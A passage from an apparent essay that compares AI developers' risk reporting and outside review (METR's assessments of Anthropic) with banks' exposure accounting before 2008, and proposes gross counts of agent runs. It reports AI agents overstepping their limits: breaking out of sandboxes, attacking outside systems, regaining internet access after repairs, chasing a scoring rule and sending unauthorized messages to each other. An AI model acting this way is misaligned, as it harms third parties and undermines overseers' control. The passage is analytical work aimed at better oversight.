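Developers also use unreleased models. Most of the acceleration that METR found came from internal models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. METR published its review of the August risk report on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. Two more models had finished training by then. An assessment on that schedule could be correct about the models it covers but omit the ones the company is using by the time anyone reads it.

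Testing by partners is another gap. Anthropic's testing partner ran powerful unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards, on systems that Anthropic had not fully checked. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before running such tests. This extends its controls to its partners' computers, as consolidation extended a bank's capital rules to its conduits.

Anthropic's August report left out cyber risk by definition, because it concentrated on loss of control over AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it odd to exclude cyber risks from the main threats, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. Anthropic dealt with cyber risk elsewhere, but the report covered February to July 2026, and the serious accidents Anthropic disclosed at the end of July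 were cyber incidents. Prince similarly thought it consistent to put Citigroup's subprime exposure at $13 billion while super-senior positions appeared under another heading.

The hardest case is a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Other people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it or find out how many copies are running. Citigroup had to take the paper behind its liquidity puts once investors had left, but it knew the amount. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its agents.

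### What outside reviewers could see

Bank supervisors could demand records by law, yet the OCC's systems did not show Citigroup's liquidity puts. METR depends on what developers agree to share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a review of a report can find only the flaws that appear in it. Checking all the arithmetic in UBS's risk reports would not have revealed the $50 billion.

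Anthropic then gave METR much more access. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently, initially for eight weeks.

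METR's study of the speed of research began before that arrangement and was less open to the public. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had good reason to want to see it.

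Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. He also promised a report on how the company measures up to its own policy. His argument about helping other developers has no real equivalent in banking. UBS's rivals might have profited from knowing its positions, but publishing them would not have made CDOs more dangerous.

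Zvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR agreed the terms of its reviews with the company it was reviewing.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks could have found their gross exposure by adding up the face values of their positions. An AI model has no face value, and the computing power it uses and its number of users are poor guides to how much harm it could do, so a developer first has to decide what to add up.

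AI harm also has no market price. When subprime bond prices fell in 2007, they exposed the banks' mistakes within months and gave AIG's customers grounds to demand collateral. Nothing similar forces a developer to recognize that a safeguard is weaker than it thought. Most of the evidence in this section comes from companies that searched their own files and published what they found.

The record of losses from AI is also short, so nobody can calculate a 99% VaR for an AI model with any confidence. Developers are therefore less likely to be misled by such a figure than banks were, which turned decades of reassuring mortgage data into precise figures that were badly wrong. But developers are also less able to prove that a proposed limit is too strict or too lax.

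UBS's own shareholders were the first to lose money on its CDOs, and the bank had every reason to care once it understood the position. The AI break-ins instead harmed Hugging Face, the organizations that Claude attacked and the owners of the 15 systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It did pause part of its training and keep its largest planned training run on hold for a time. But a company that bears only some of the harm from a failure has less reason to count the full exposure.

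The most important difference is that an AI agent can look for gaps in its own limits, which a CDO could not do. Traders looked for gaps in bank limits, and there were relatively few of them. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of the repairs, and some then spent days trying to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not apply. An agent classified as "isolated" can therefore make that classification false by its own actions. In this respect, AI containment needs more frequent checking than a bank's positions did.

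A developer, however, can usually stop what it is doing when a problem appears. UBS could not sell its tranches at any acceptable price in August 2007, but Anthropic ended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem. Stopping is possible only while the developer controls the model, and it helps only if the developer notices the problem in time.

### What could a gross count measure?

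A gross count for AI would record how much activity could cause harm, without deducting anything for safeguards. It might include the number of agents running, the number of runs with network access, and the number without each type of safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently hold much of the necessary data, because they used it to reconstruct the incidents.

The count would need a sensible denominator. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The wider search brought the total to 7 in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, even though the number of break-ins rose. The wider search included many records in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Bushnell similarly made Citigroup's super-senior position look small by comparing it with the group's total assets.

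A low failure rate per run can also hide connections between failures. At the earlier rate of 1 failure in 100,000 runs, a million independent runs would produce ten failures on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. If the runs instead come in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group shares a computer service whose failure makes the whole group fail, the average is still ten. But there is now a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that a thousand or more agents get out at once. A developer in the second situation could run many rounds of tests without a failure and conclude that its isolation worked.

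It would help to count runs by what they share, such as a sandbox design, an outside vendor or a type of task. The Hugging Face incident shows why. Before it, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying riskier methods, so it would have been useful to track the number of runs on apparently impossible tasks, even without a view on whether an agent could escape.

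METR has asked developers to record incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. An incident log does not measure exposure, because it contains only what has gone wrong and been noticed. OpenAI later found that unauthorized messages between agents had been increasing during one of the training runs that produced the model, and a log of serious incidents would have left most of those messages out.

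Raw counts have the same weakness as notional limits. A run that edits a presentation counts the same as one that attacks a network. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Developers could weight runs by length, capability or access, but each weight is a judgement that someone under pressure could adjust. Keeping the unweighted count next to the weighted one would at least make the adjustment visible.

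A developer would still have to decide how many runs are too many. It could base the limit on how many alerts its staff can handle, which doesn't require a forecast of how much harm an agent would do. OpenAI now expects the people who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Suppose ten people are on duty and each can examine two alerts an hour. If one agent in 10,000 sets off such an alert each hour, they can keep up with 200,000 agents. If one in 1,000 does, they can keep up with only 20,000, and a company running more than that would have to hire more people, improve the monitor or run fewer agents.
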